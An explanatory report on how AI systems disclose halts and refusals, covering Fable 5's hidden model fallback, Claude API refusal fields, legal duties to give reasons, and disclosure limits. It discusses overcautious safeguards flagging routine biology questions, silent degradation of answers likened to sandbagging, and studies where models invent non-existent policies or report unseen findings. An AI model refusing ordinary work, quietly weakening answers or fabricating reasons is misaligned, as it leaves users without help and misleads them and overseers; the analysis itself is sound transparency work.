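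The way evaluators treated refusals made a large difference to Fable's score. Vals AI, which compares models on practical tasks and academic tests, ran Fable on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, but it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. Both figures are valid. The first is close to what a customer with fallback to another model would get, and the second shows how often Fable itself would produce a correct answer.

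In Anthropic's tests, Fable scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, against 88.0% for Mythos and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.8 had taken over in 20.9% of Fable's trials, so readers can see that safeguards might explain much of the gap with Mythos. If the safeguards had weakened Fable silently, outside testers would have seen only a lower score and might have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

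A refusal can distort a score in a similar way if nobody looks for it. By default, UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, sends refused tasks to be scored, and they typically get zero. *Fallbacks*, a page in Inspect's documentation, warns that this is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Testers can therefore choose a setting that turns each refusal into an error.

### The earlier complaints about ChatGPT

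In September 2025, nine months before the Fable dispute, OpenAI introduced new safety rules. ChatGPT users complained when they found that it was moving some of their conversations to more conservative models. According to The News International's *OpenAI slammed over ChatGPT model switching rules*, they received no notification and could not turn the switching off. Some felt they were missing out on the models they had signed up for. The article does not give the number of people affected.

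OpenAI's response included restoring access to older models, but choosing a model is not much use if the system can still replace it without telling the user. A label naming the model that answered would have dealt with the complaint about notice. It would not have revealed Fable's original limits, because Fable 5 was still the model answering.

### How a program learns of a fallback

Many people use Claude through products built by other companies, so whether they learn of a refusal depends on what information Anthropic's API sends to those companies' software. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, the API does not retry a refused request unless the developer asks it to. The developer can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one. When fallback is on and the first model's classifiers decline a request, the response contains three signs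 of what happened.

The "model" field contains the name of the model that produced the answer. A "fallback" block marks where one model's output ends and the next model's begins, and records both models' names and the policy category behind the refusal. The "usage.iterations" list has an entry for each attempt, including the ones that failed. A model that declined appears there as "message", and the fallback model that ran appears as "fallback_message".

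The position of the block matters because a classifier can interrupt an answer halfway. If the text appears on screen as the model writes it, the fallback model continues the unfinished answer, so one answer can contain the work of two models. The "model" field arrives at the start, so it still holds the name of the first model, Fable. A product that reads only this field would credit the whole answer to Fable. The product needs to detect the block and show a notice at that point.

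A program can also miss a refusal because the API returns it as a successful response (HTTP status 200) rather than an error. In a batch, where a developer submits many requests together, the API labels a refused item "succeeded". A firm that checks only for errors could run 5,000 documents through Claude overnight, see no failures, and have no results for 200 of the documents.

### The gap left by sticky routing

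After a fallback, the API records which model answered and sends later requests in that conversation directly to that model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids paying for an attempt that the classifiers would predictably stop again. The API keeps the routing decision for about an hour, but may try the original model again at any time.

On these later turns, no model has declined anything, so the response has no fallback block. The other two signs are still there:

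| What happened | "model" field | Fallback block | List of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | Fable | None | No "fallback_message" entry |
| Fable declines before writing anything, Opus answers | Opus | Present | "message" for Fable, "fallback_message" for Opus |
| Sticky routing sends the turn to Opus | Opus | None | "fallback_message" for Opus only |

Suppose a biology teacher asks Fable about a virus, and the classifier sends the question to Opus 4.8. Her school's app shows a notice. Later in the same conversation, she asks for help with a difficult statistics problem, which no classifier would flag, and Opus answers that too. If the app displays a notice only when it finds a fallback block, she will see no second notice and reasonably assume that Fable is back.

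The app can avoid this by checking the list of attempts on every turn. A "fallback_message" entry shows that a fallback model ran, and the stop reason shows whether it answered or also refused. Displaying the current model's name throughout the conversation would be better still, because people who join later or missed the first notice would also see it.

UK AISI's Inspect software already handles this case by recording a sticky turn as a fallback. Testers can see the total number of fallbacks for each task and a label on each affected answer. According to AISI's page, the API does not report the refusal category when a fallback model answers, but Anthropic's guide shows the category inside the fallback block. The pages may describe different versions of the API, so a developer who needs the category should test whether the API returns it.

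### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's constitution, the document that lets Claude withhold its reasons for declining but not the fact that it is declining, also addresses weakened answers directly. In the passage that Forethought quotes, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is failing to, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". (Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.)

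Forethought argues that the hidden limits plausibly went against this commitment. Anthropic could reply that the constitution describes what it trains the model to do, while the limits were part of the system around the model. Either way, the user gets a worse answer without warning. Forethought therefore suggests that companies apply such promises to the whole deployed system, or publish a separate "system spec" for it. It also wants them to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers for selected requests. It adds that disclosure should be prominent, which would rule out a single passage deep in a system card.

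The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has the assistant follow instructions from users and developers except in certain categories that require "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion gives the user as much help as the rules allow. Notifying the user matters more with a safe completion than with a refusal, because the user could mistake a partial answer for a complete one. If a user asks for a full repair procedure and the assistant leaves out a dangerous step, it should say that a step is missing, even if it won't describe it.

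Under the document, the assistant should also express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. That passage is about limiting the damage from the assistant's mistakes, but the reasoning applies equally to information the assistant leaves out on purpose. Neither passage settles whether ChatGPT should announce a change of model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as the company's formal framework for "model behavior", while the complaints of September 2025 were about which model people got.

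### Whom to tell

The user needs a message in ordinary language, shown where the work appears. "Opus 4.8 answered this because a safety filter stopped Fable 5" is enough to start with. Anthropic's own apps tell users which model took over. With the API, the notice goes to the developer's software, and the user sees it only if the developer passes it on. In some other Claude interfaces, according to Anthropic, the system switches models by default and records a session event, which an ordinary user may never open.

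The organisation that deploys the system needs to see patterns in blocked requests as well as individual cases. One blocked request looks like bad luck to the employee who made it, but forty in a week may mean that a classifier has started to block the firm's normal work. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert for any gap between the two counts, since the gap represents unanswered requests.

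The calling program needs a machine-readable signal that a halt has happened, especially when one agent hands parts of a job to others. Anthropic warns that fallback settings do not carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so a refusal there may end that part of the work. Suppose an agent asks ten subagents to review one supplier each, and a classifier stops one of them. If the main agent receives an empty result with no explanation, it may write a comparison of nine suppliers, and the manager who reads it could reject the tenth without realising that nobody reviewed it. The main agent should receive the refusal along with the other results and include it in the final report.

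Third parties who rely on the work are the easiest to forget. The AI provider usually doesn't know who they are, but the deploying organisation does, so it should tell them about the halt. It can limit the message to what changes for them. A pharmacy's patients need to know that their prescriptions are late and whom to call. They don't need to know which classifier stopped the software, and they should not be told what another patient asked.

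Some fallbacks need less disclosure. If an accountant uses Fable to look for errors in a client's books, and Opus 4.8 takes over for some pages, she can check those pages herself before she signs the report. The client loses nothing and probably doesn't need a notice. But if she sends the output unchecked, or has told the client that Fable reviewed everything, the client should know which pages Fable didn't review.

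## Stating the rule, the evidence and the uncertainty

When an AI system stops someone's work and explains why, they can correct a mistake, supply what was missing or take the task elsewhere. A statement of reasons sets out the rule the system applied, the facts it relied on, what remains uncertain and how to seek review.

### What a statement should contain

A usable statement covers eight points:

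- The action stopped: the particular payment, file or message, and whether the halt covers only that step or the whole task.
- The rule: the actual rule, in enough detail for the reader to look it up. "Security policy" could mean any of a hundred rules.
- The facts relied on: what the system found and where, for example a change of bank details in an email on Wednesday.
- Who or what decided: the model, a classifier, a member of staff or the provider's account system.
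- What is uncertain: what the system does not know, or what the rule leaves unclear.
- What would change the outcome: a document, a phone call or a narrower request.
- The present state of the work: which steps are finished, which have not started, and whether anything will happen without further instructions.
- How to seek review: whom to ask, by when, and what happens if nobody decides.

Staff who have to repair a database that was only partly moved need to know the state of the work first, but this is easy to leave out because it is not a reason for the refusal.

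Small halts need only part of the list, but a business that has lost its account needs all eight points.

### Three legal templates

Some laws already make companies give reasons. These laws show what a duty to explain can require, although lawmakers did not write them for halted agents.

Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), hosting services, which store what their users upload, must give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content or an account because they consider the content illegal or against their terms. Such restrictions include removing a post, making it harder to find or suspending the account behind it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the statement should help users understand the decision and potentially challenge it. According to Logora's *Statement of reasons*, a software vendor's glossary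 entry, the host must identify the restriction, the law or clause behind it, the facts and circumstances, and any use of automated means. It must also list the user's options: an internal complaint, an out-of-court settlement body and the courts.

How specific the facts must be is open to argument. In a complaint about YouTube, the German civil-rights organisation GFF argues that the explanation must fit the individual case and identify the disputed aspect of the content, because users must be able to assess and use their remedies. On that reading, naming the policy is not enough, since a user can hardly dispute a breach without knowing which part of the video caused it.

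American credit law requires less structure but more specific facts. Terms.Law's *Automated decision-making and explainability* (2025), a guide by a California lawyer, describes the notice that a lender must send after refusing credit or worsening its terms. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require "specific reasons for the action taken". According to the guide, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, expects specific and accurate reasons even from a lender that uses a complex model, and does not accept "your score was too low". An agency can withdraw guidance more easily than a regulation, so a lender should check that this guidance still applies. The guide's sample notice lists high debt payments relative to income, two recent delinquencies and heavy use of existing credit. The applicant can check each of these and see roughly what to improve.

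Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

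The start date of this right is unclear. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union (2026) adopted an amending regulation, the AI omnibus, which postponed three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of the companies involved (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in another chapter, so on the face of the text the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

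A company could still argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody can use the right before December 2027. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Until a court or the Commission decides the question, a deployer would be wise to answer such requests now.

The laws compare as follows:

| | DSA, Article 17 | US credit notice, as Terms.Law describes it | AI Act, Article 86 |
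|---|---|---|---|
| How the person gets it | The host must send it | The lender must send it | The person must ask |
| Rule | The law or the clause in the terms | Not required | Perhaps, as a "main element" |
| Facts | Facts and circumstances of the case | Specific reasons about the applicant | Main elements of the decision |
| Who or what decided | Any use of automated means | Not required | The AI system's role |
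| Uncertainty | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| What would change the outcome | Not required | Only by implication | Not required |
| State of the work | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Review | Complaint, settlement body, courts | Not required | Not required |

All three leave out uncertainty and the state of the work, probably because they deal with finished decisions, such as refusing a loan, that leave nothing half done. For an AI halt, the DSA is the best starting point because it covers the most points and includes review. The credit notice is a better guide to how specific the facts should be.

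### The Claude API's refusal object

When a safety classifier stops a request to one of Anthropic's models, the API returns a small object called "stop_details" with the refusal. Its "category" field holds one of five values, which Anthropic defines in its guide for developers:

- "cyber": the request could enable cyber harm, such as malware.
- "bio": it could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods.
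- "frontier_llm": it could help to develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.
- "reasoning_extraction": it asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer.
- "general_harms": it falls under some other part of the usage policy.

The "explanation" field holds a sentence for people to read. Anthropic warns that the wording may change, so developers should display the sentence but not write software that depends on it. Both fields are null (empty) when a refusal doesn't fit a named category, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent. Since "general_harms" already covers the rest of the usage policy, a developer who receives two nulls can hardly guess what the objection was.

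Another field, "recommended_model", appears only if the developer has turned on fallback. It is the object's only guidance on what to do next, and it names a model to try when the API skipped the fallback attempt, for instance because the fallback model was at its rate limit.

Measured against the eight points, the object does best on what happened and worst on why. Its category names an area of policy, which can be broad. A security engineer who sees "cyber" can't tell whether the problem was a piece of code, a target's name or the whole purpose of the request. The object has no field for the facts that set off the classifier, how close the decision was or how to seek review. A reader could also easily think Fable made the decision, because the response's "model" field reads "claude-fable-5" in Anthropic's example, even though a classifier made it.

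The response object gives some information about the state of the work. If the content is empty and the output token count is zero, the model wrote nothing. If the refusal came halfway through an answer, Anthropic advises developers to discard the unfinished text. But the object describes only one response, so it can't show, for example, that the agent sent three emails two steps earlier.

Anthropic knows more about its error rates than the object shows. It warns in its guide that benign or beneficial work can also trigger a refusal in every category except "reasoning_extraction". As of September 2026, it charges for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories ("bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction") because it measures low volumes of false positives there. The person using an app sees none of this information, but a developer who reads the guide closely could infer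 that a "cyber" refusal is more likely to be a mistake than a "bio" one, though a low volume of errors doesn't necessarily mean a low error rate.

The guide is sometimes more helpful than the object. A "reasoning_extraction" refusal usually comes from a prompt that tells the model to write out its thinking, perhaps in a section marked for notes. Anthropic says the developer can instead ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result. If a reworded request still fails, the developer should contact support with the request's identifier. This advice covers what would change the outcome and where to go next, and Anthropic could put a short version of it in the object.

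There are reasons to keep the object brief, since it is a signal from one program to another and extra detail might help attackers. The developer can also supply much of what is missing, because the developer's software has details of the task, the steps it finished and the colleague who can help. For a refusal with two nulls, an app could display "A safety check stopped this request without giving a category. The draft is saved, and nothing has gone to the client."

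The app should not ask a model to fill in the missing reason, because models sometimes invent one. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) found that older models blamed a non-existent policy for an empty database result in 0.25% of cases, and in 3.95% when their instructions stressed privacy.

### Fable 5's "intentionally broad" safeguards

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026 after a U.S. export-control order, and restored it for some users at the start of July. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that people were soon posting screenshots of biology questions that its safeguards had flagged, including how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly and what the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research are. A user who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer along with a notice that the system had flagged the conversation. These screenshots show that such mistakes happened, but not how common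 they were.

In the notice, Anthropic described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now" and warned that they "may flag safe, routine coding, cybersecurity or biology work". It added that this let it offer Mythos-level abilities sooner.

This is unusually candid, and it tells users that an automated safeguard made the decision. But the admission of error is general and applies equally to the caterpillar question and to a request for help growing a dangerous pathogen, so neither user can tell from it whether the flag was right in their case. The notice also explains why the filter is broad, but not what the filter found in a question about butterflies. As NDTV Profit quotes it, the notice includes no rule, no facts about the question and no way to request a review.

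A notice about the particular case might read: "A biology filter flagged this question. Our rule covers dangerous lab methods, and your school-level question about insects does not appear to break it. Another model has answered. You can use this link to report a mistake."

Anthropic could not get that text from the classifier alone, because a classifier that recognised the question as harmless would not have flagged it. It would need a second check, such as a model that compares the flagged question with the written rule. If that check were reliable, it could simply lift the halt, and the user would not need a notice. The second check's explanation might also differ from what triggered the classifier. The general notice is probably enough for a trivia question that another model answers anyway, but a cancer researcher with a grant application due that night needs more than that.

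### How to state uncertainty

A statement should separate missing facts from unclear rules, because different people resolve them. In the invoice case, the agent doesn't know whether the supplier really changed its bank, and anybody who can reach the supplier can find out. Suppose instead that the supplier's finance director has confirmed the new details on a video call, but the payer's rule requires confirmation "by telephone". The facts are then clear, but somebody with authority over the rule has to decide whether a video call counts. "We could not verify this payment" would fit both situations, and in the second it might lead a clerk to phone a supplier who has no new information.

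Naming the missing fact also helps. Terms.Law suggests that when a lender's model is unsure, the lender could write that it is not confident the applicant can repay, and invite them to reapply with updated information. The applicant would learn that the lender had doubts, but not whether a payslip or a corrected address would resolve those doubts.

A classifier typically gives each request a score, often between 0 and 1, and stops those above a threshold. Reporting a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the request breaks the rule is correct only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of requests with scores near 0.9 do break the rule.

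To find out how often requests with a given score break the rule, a provider can sample past requests, have people judge them without seeing the scores, and compare the results at each score level. If only 30 of 100 requests that scored about 0.9 broke the rule, the figure to report is 30%.

A high accuracy figure can mislead too. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 dangerous requests and 999 legitimate ones. A flagged request has only about a 9% chance of being dangerous, even though the classifier classifies about 99% of all requests correctly. A user whose request is blocked should be told that 9% figure.

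A refusal threshold that works for one group of users may fail for another. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, built a search tool that refuses to return results when it predicts that they are useless. They set the threshold using searches by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, aiming to wrongly refuse at most 5% of answerable questions. On two sets of test questions, the false refusal rate was 5.4% and 7.0% when Qwen3-8B did the searching, but 13.6% and 12.3% when Claude Haiku 4.5 used the same tool. Similarly, a provider that has measured its biology filter's error rate on the general public shouldn't quote that rate to a hospital laboratory.

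A provider that has no calibrated figure can describe the weakness in words: "This filter reacts to the topic and often stops ordinary laboratory work." If it has counts, it should give them. Suppose the payer's records show that 3 of the last 60 changes of bank details were fraudulent. The reader can work out the 5% rate from "3 of 60" and see how few cases it is based on. With a sample this small, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 14%.

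Calling the supplier is the cheapest option across that range, so the invoice statement can give the right phone number instead of the percentage.

### How people respond to a refusal

The best evidence on wording for people comes from Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They had 480 Americans rate a chatbot's replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful. The researchers supplied a motive with each request. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book, or looking for ones to turn against a group of people. The chatbot replied in one of five styles:

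- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of help on a safer topic
- partial compliance, a vague and general answer that never mentions refusing
- a full answer.

The participants gave 3,840 sets of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration. They liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Adding a reason to a refusal improved the ratings, especially for transparency, and was slightly better overall than offering another topic. Partial compliance was the most popular way of withholding help, lowering the positive ratings by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The ratings depended heavily on whether the reply matched what the participants expected, and their supposed motives made almost no difference.

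The result on giving reasons supports doing so. The result on partial compliance is more awkward, because this style hides the fact that the AI has stopped short of fully helping. Zheng and colleagues define it as deliberately vague or incomplete, and acknowledge that it creates an illusion of compliance. People may therefore like it partly because they do not notice what was left out.

The study could not show whether this misleads people in practice, because participants judged single, prewritten replies while playing a role and never had to rely on an answer. Their ratings show what people like to read, which may differ from what helps them correct a mistake. Zheng and colleagues did not test a partial answer with a note of what is missing, which seems the obvious style to try next.

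### How programs respond to a refusal

The first reader of a statement is often another program, such as an agent whose search, payment or database tool has stopped. Chandradevan and colleagues also tested what agents do when their search tool refuses. They gave agents questions to answer from 21 million Wikipedia passages, sometimes after removing the passages that contained the answer. When the answer was missing, an ordinary tool returned irrelevant passages and the agents often answered wrongly. In the main experiment, the tool refused whenever the answer was missing, with the explanation that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

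The explained refusal raised average abstention on unanswerable questions from 24.4% to 83.7% for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, and cut their wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 barely reacted, with abstention rising from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions, so ignoring the refusal was not always a mistake. An instruction in their system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) worked better, raising abstention to 17.3%. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, almost never abstained. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, it reported in its reasoning a finding it had never seen.

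The wording mattered for the three agents that complied:

| What the tool returned | Share of unanswerable questions on which the agents abstained |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 24.4% |
| Results with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code with an explanation | 83.7% |
| The explanation, with advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

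The warning failed because it came attached to the usual passages, and the agents used them anyway. So a system that has stopped something should report that clearly instead of returning a doubtful result with a caution. The explanation added only about four points over the bare code, and the advice on what to do next added nearly nine more.

These figures come from a tool that refused only when the answer was missing. A realistic detector, which has to guess whether the answer is missing, had a much smaller effect, raising Qwen3-8B's abstention from 15.2% to 25.7% on one set of questions and from 12.3% to 25.7% on the other. An agent might also treat a safety halt differently from a failed search.

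Advice can backfire if the reader can't follow it. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examines 150 tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools. Many of the error messages are written for human developers. Of the 67 that suggest a remedy for a login problem, 62 tell the reader to run a command in a terminal, change a configuration or open a web page, steps that an agent limited to the server's tools can't take.

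Xu and Wu then tested five OpenAI models with only such tools. When a login had expired and the message gave just the cause, the models completed an average of 82% of the tasks. When the message also included an instruction to run a terminal command, they completed 45%, although they had a login tool that would have solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the newest models, fell from 75% to 6% and usually left the user to fix the login. Replacing the command with the name of the login tool raised the average to 84%.

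Another of their results matters more for halts. When a tool rejected a call because of a rate limit and the message was only "Operation failed", the models recovered by repeating the call in 59% of cases. When the message named the rate limit, they recovered in only 5%, because they nearly always stopped. Repeating the call was the right response in that test, but it would usually be wrong after a deliberate halt. A vague message could therefore lead an agent to retry the action that somebody wanted to stop.

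### Two statements for the halted invoice

Here is a poor statement for the invented supplier's invoice:

> This payment could not be completed because it may breach our security policy. Please try again later or contact your administrator.

The accounts clerk can't tell which of the day's payments has stopped or what is wrong with it. "Could not be completed" suggests a technical fault, and "try again later" is bad advice when the bank's cut-off is that afternoon. An agent might follow that advice and resend the payment.

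A good statement might read:

> **The €40,000 payment to the supplier for invoice 2217, due today, is on hold, and the money has not left the account.** The other 11 payments in today's run have gone through. Payment rule 6 requires somebody to confirm new bank details with the supplier before the first payment to them. The details were changed on Wednesday after an email, and the payment agent found no record of a call, so it applied the rule automatically. Nobody in accounts has looked at the case yet. We do not know whether the supplier sent the email, but you can check by calling the number in the signed contract, not the one in the email. If the supplier confirms the details and you record the call under invoice 2217 by 15:00, the payment will go out today. If you think rule 6 does not apply, you can ask the finance manager before 15:00. Without a decision, the payment will stay on hold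 and the delay will cost €500 a day from tomorrow.

This covers all eight points in about 150 words, and the bold line contains what a busy reader needs first. It separates the missing fact from the possible dispute about the rule and refers each to someone who can deal with it. It also avoids accusing the supplier, which matters if someone forwards it.

The payment agent needs the same content in a form software can read: the status "paused", the rule number, the missing fact, the deadline and one permitted next step. That step should use a tool the agent has, such as one that sends a confirmation request to the accounts team. If the step were to phone the supplier and the agent couldn't make calls, it might give up without alerting anyone.

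Once somebody has made the call, the system should send the outcome to everyone who received the first message. Otherwise a colleague who reads the first message on Monday might pay the invoice a second time.

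## What may be kept secret, and from whom

A provider that has told a user about a halt may still want to withhold details that could do harm if the wrong person learned them, such as a classifier's score for the request or the name of a customer who complained. Withholding these details is much less serious than hiding the halt itself, since the user can still ask for a review.

Four grounds can justify holding a detail back:

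- Helping an attacker: the detail would show somebody how to get a forbidden request past the safeguard.
- Exposing another person's data: the halt depends on a colleague's complaint, for example, or on another customer's records.
- Trade secrets: the detail is valuable because competitors don't have it, such as the design of a classifier.
- An investigation in progress: the detail would warn a suspect, who could then move money or delete evidence.

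If a provider cites only "security", nobody can tell which ground it means or when the reason for secrecy will end. Courts and legislatures faced all four conflicts long before anyone delegated work to AI agents. They usually limit the detail to fewer people, so somebody can still check it.

### The gist rule in British security cases

A provider that explains its classifier may help attackers, just as a government that reveals how it caught one suspect may help others avoid detection. British courts dealt with the government's problem in cases about control orders, which restricted the movements of people the government suspected of involvement in terrorism. The strictest orders came close to house arrest. The suspect and his own lawyers could not see the secret evidence, known as closed material. A special advocate, a lawyer who represented the suspect's interests, could see it but could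 not then communicate with him without the court's permission.

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), often called *AF (No 3)*, three men successfully challenged their control orders in the House of Lords. Lord Phillips held that a suspect must receive "sufficient information about the allegations against him" to give the special advocate useful instructions. Lawyers call this minimum the gist. The state may withhold its sources and the finer detail, but if it discloses only general assertions and the case depends decisively on closed material, the hearing is unfair however strong that material is.

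Lord Phillips took an example from a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. If the state alleges that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a certain place between certain dates, he can offer an alibi without learning who reported him. If it alleges only that he is involved in terrorism, he can only deny it.

The same distinction applies to a blocked request. "This could enable cyber harm" is a general assertion, whereas a user can answer "At 10:40 your agent wrote a script that tries thousands of passwords on a server", perhaps by showing that she owns the server. Neither statement reveals the classifier's score, which would be far more useful to an attacker probing the filter.

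A special advocate can't make up for a suspect not being told the gist of the case against them. Mr Justice Ouseley, whom the House of Lords quoted, explained that advocates can test whether evidence is reliable and consistent but can't supply an innocent explanation that only the suspect knows. An AI reviewer who reads the whole record without hearing from the user has the same difficulty.

Lord Hoffmann accepted the rule "with very considerable regret", because the European court had left him no real choice. He thought that evidence which looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is. In the court below, Lord Justice Sedley had called it "seductively easy" to conclude that a case is unanswerable after hearing only one side. Sedley's argument is the stronger one when applied to AI halts, because Lord Hoffmann was relying on experienced judges who had examined each case, whereas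 a filter for rare dangers can be wrong about most of the requests it flags.

A government that refuses to disclose the gist can keep its secret, but it can't then use the evidence, and the order may fail. This gives officials a reason to reconsider how much they can disclose. In an earlier control-order case, Baroness Hale observed that authorities under pressure often find they can disclose more than they first thought.

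Lord Phillips applied the rule where the consequences are about as severe as those of a control order. As a design standard, it fits best where a halt threatens someone's livelihood.

### Tipping off a suspect

Anti-money-laundering law goes further than the gist rule because it can temporarily stop a bank from giving any reason. Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money must report it to the National Crime Agency. Bank staff who reveal the report commit the crime of tipping off if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation, and they can be imprisoned for up to two years. American law also forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported.

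This secrecy has limits. If the bank asks the agency for consent to make the payment, the agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal holds the payment for up to 31 more days, and a court can extend that by up to 186 days. The customer can see that the money hasn't arrived, and the bank can say the payment is delayed, as long as its wording does not reveal the report.

A bank that lets an AI model answer its customers should keep any report it makes about a customer out of the model's reach, because a persistent customer may coax the model into revealing it. The bank should also use the same wording for every payment it holds for checks. If customers see "we cannot give details at present" only when the bank has reported them, that sentence will tip them off. The model should not lie by blaming a technical fault.

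Tipping-off laws cover banks and certain other businesses. A company that supplies AI models usually isn't one of them, so it can't cite these laws when it refuses to explain an ordinary misuse flag. It may still have a practical reason to withhold an explanation briefly, for example while it traces a group of stolen accounts. The British rules on closed material also listed detecting and preventing crime as a reason for secrecy, but a judge had to approve the secrecy.

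### Trade secrets and other people's data

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the company claimed a trade secret. It gave her a score and told her that certain data about her had received "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, but the operator had been told the opposite.

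In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person who faces a fully automated decision with serious effects to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. It could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

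The ruling reduces the conflict over trade secrets. A company can often explain what would have changed a decision without revealing its formula, and revealing the formula would not have satisfied the law anyway.

If a company believes that a proper explanation would expose a trade secret or somebody else's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

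In CK's case, an expert appointed by the Austrian court also wanted her to receive a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after her own, all calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account. An authority could make that comparison itself and tell her the result without revealing anybody else's score. An AI provider could do something similar when a halt follows a customer's complaint. The reviewer would read the complaint, and the user would learn what the customer alleges and when it supposedly happened, but not who complained.

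A law firm's note, Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, predicts that the procedure will raise further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and place a heavier burden on the authorities. The procedure can also be very slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the European judgment came more than five years later. A halted task would need a reviewer who is much more readily available, with the authority or court as a fallback.

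### What Francisco Arteaga needed to answer a match

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950. Local detectives sent surveillance footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective compared a still image with the department's databases and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked his photo from a set of six. Arteaga denied the robbery, and his lawyers asked for 13 items of information about the facial recognition search.

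Some items concerned the software, including its version, source code, error rates and results in government tests. Others concerned the operator's use of it, such as how the operator had edited the photo and what the confidence scores meant. Prosecutors supplied the matching photo with its score and the ranked list of candidates in full. The trial judge refused to order the rest, partly because prosecutors planned to rely on the two witnesses, not the software.

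The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) reversed that decision. If the software had picked the wrong man, the real robber's photo would not have been in the set, and the witnesses could not have chosen it. The defence therefore needed to test the software even though a person had made the final identification. The list of candidates might also point to another suspect. An earlier New Jersey case had shown that a court can handle trade secrets by issuing a protective order, which lets the defence study the secret material but limits what it can do with it.

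Three years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court held in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) that judges should not order all 13 items automatically. In most cases, they should order at least information that identifies the tool, including how well it performs, and information about how the police used it. A party that wants to protect secret material, such as source code, must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it.

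Miles faced a murder charge, and in one of the two searches in his case the software ranked him eighth out of ten. His lawyer could use that ranking to argue that the police had overlooked other suspects, but he told the court he didn't know how helpful the source code would be. So the information a person most needs to challenge a machine's result may be fairly ordinary and not secret.

For an AI halt, the equivalent of the edited photo is the material the classifier examined. That might be only the last few pages of a long document, or it might include a message from the day before. A user who knows this can point out what the classifier missed without knowing how it works.

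### A disclosure ladder

A provider can apply these ideas by giving different people different amounts of detail. Each person in the table receives everything in the rows above, plus what is in their own row:

| Who | What they receive | Why the provider may stop there |
|---|---|---|
| User | The category, the effect on the work and the route to review | Anybody can open an account, including an attacker |
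| Verified professional | The step or passage that caused the halt, the full rule, and the evidence that would lift it | Somebody could steal or sell the account |
| Reviewer | The whole record of the case, including the score and any data about other people | One case seldom requires knowledge of the whole system |
| Auditor | Thresholds and error rates across all cases | Nothing relevant to the audit should remain secret |

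A verified professional here is somebody whose identity and work the provider has already checked.

The user's row gives the minimum to disclose when a ground for withholding applies. In the invoice case, there is no reason to hide the change of bank details from the payer's accounts clerk, so she should get the full statement. If the halt does serious damage, even an unverified user should get the gist.

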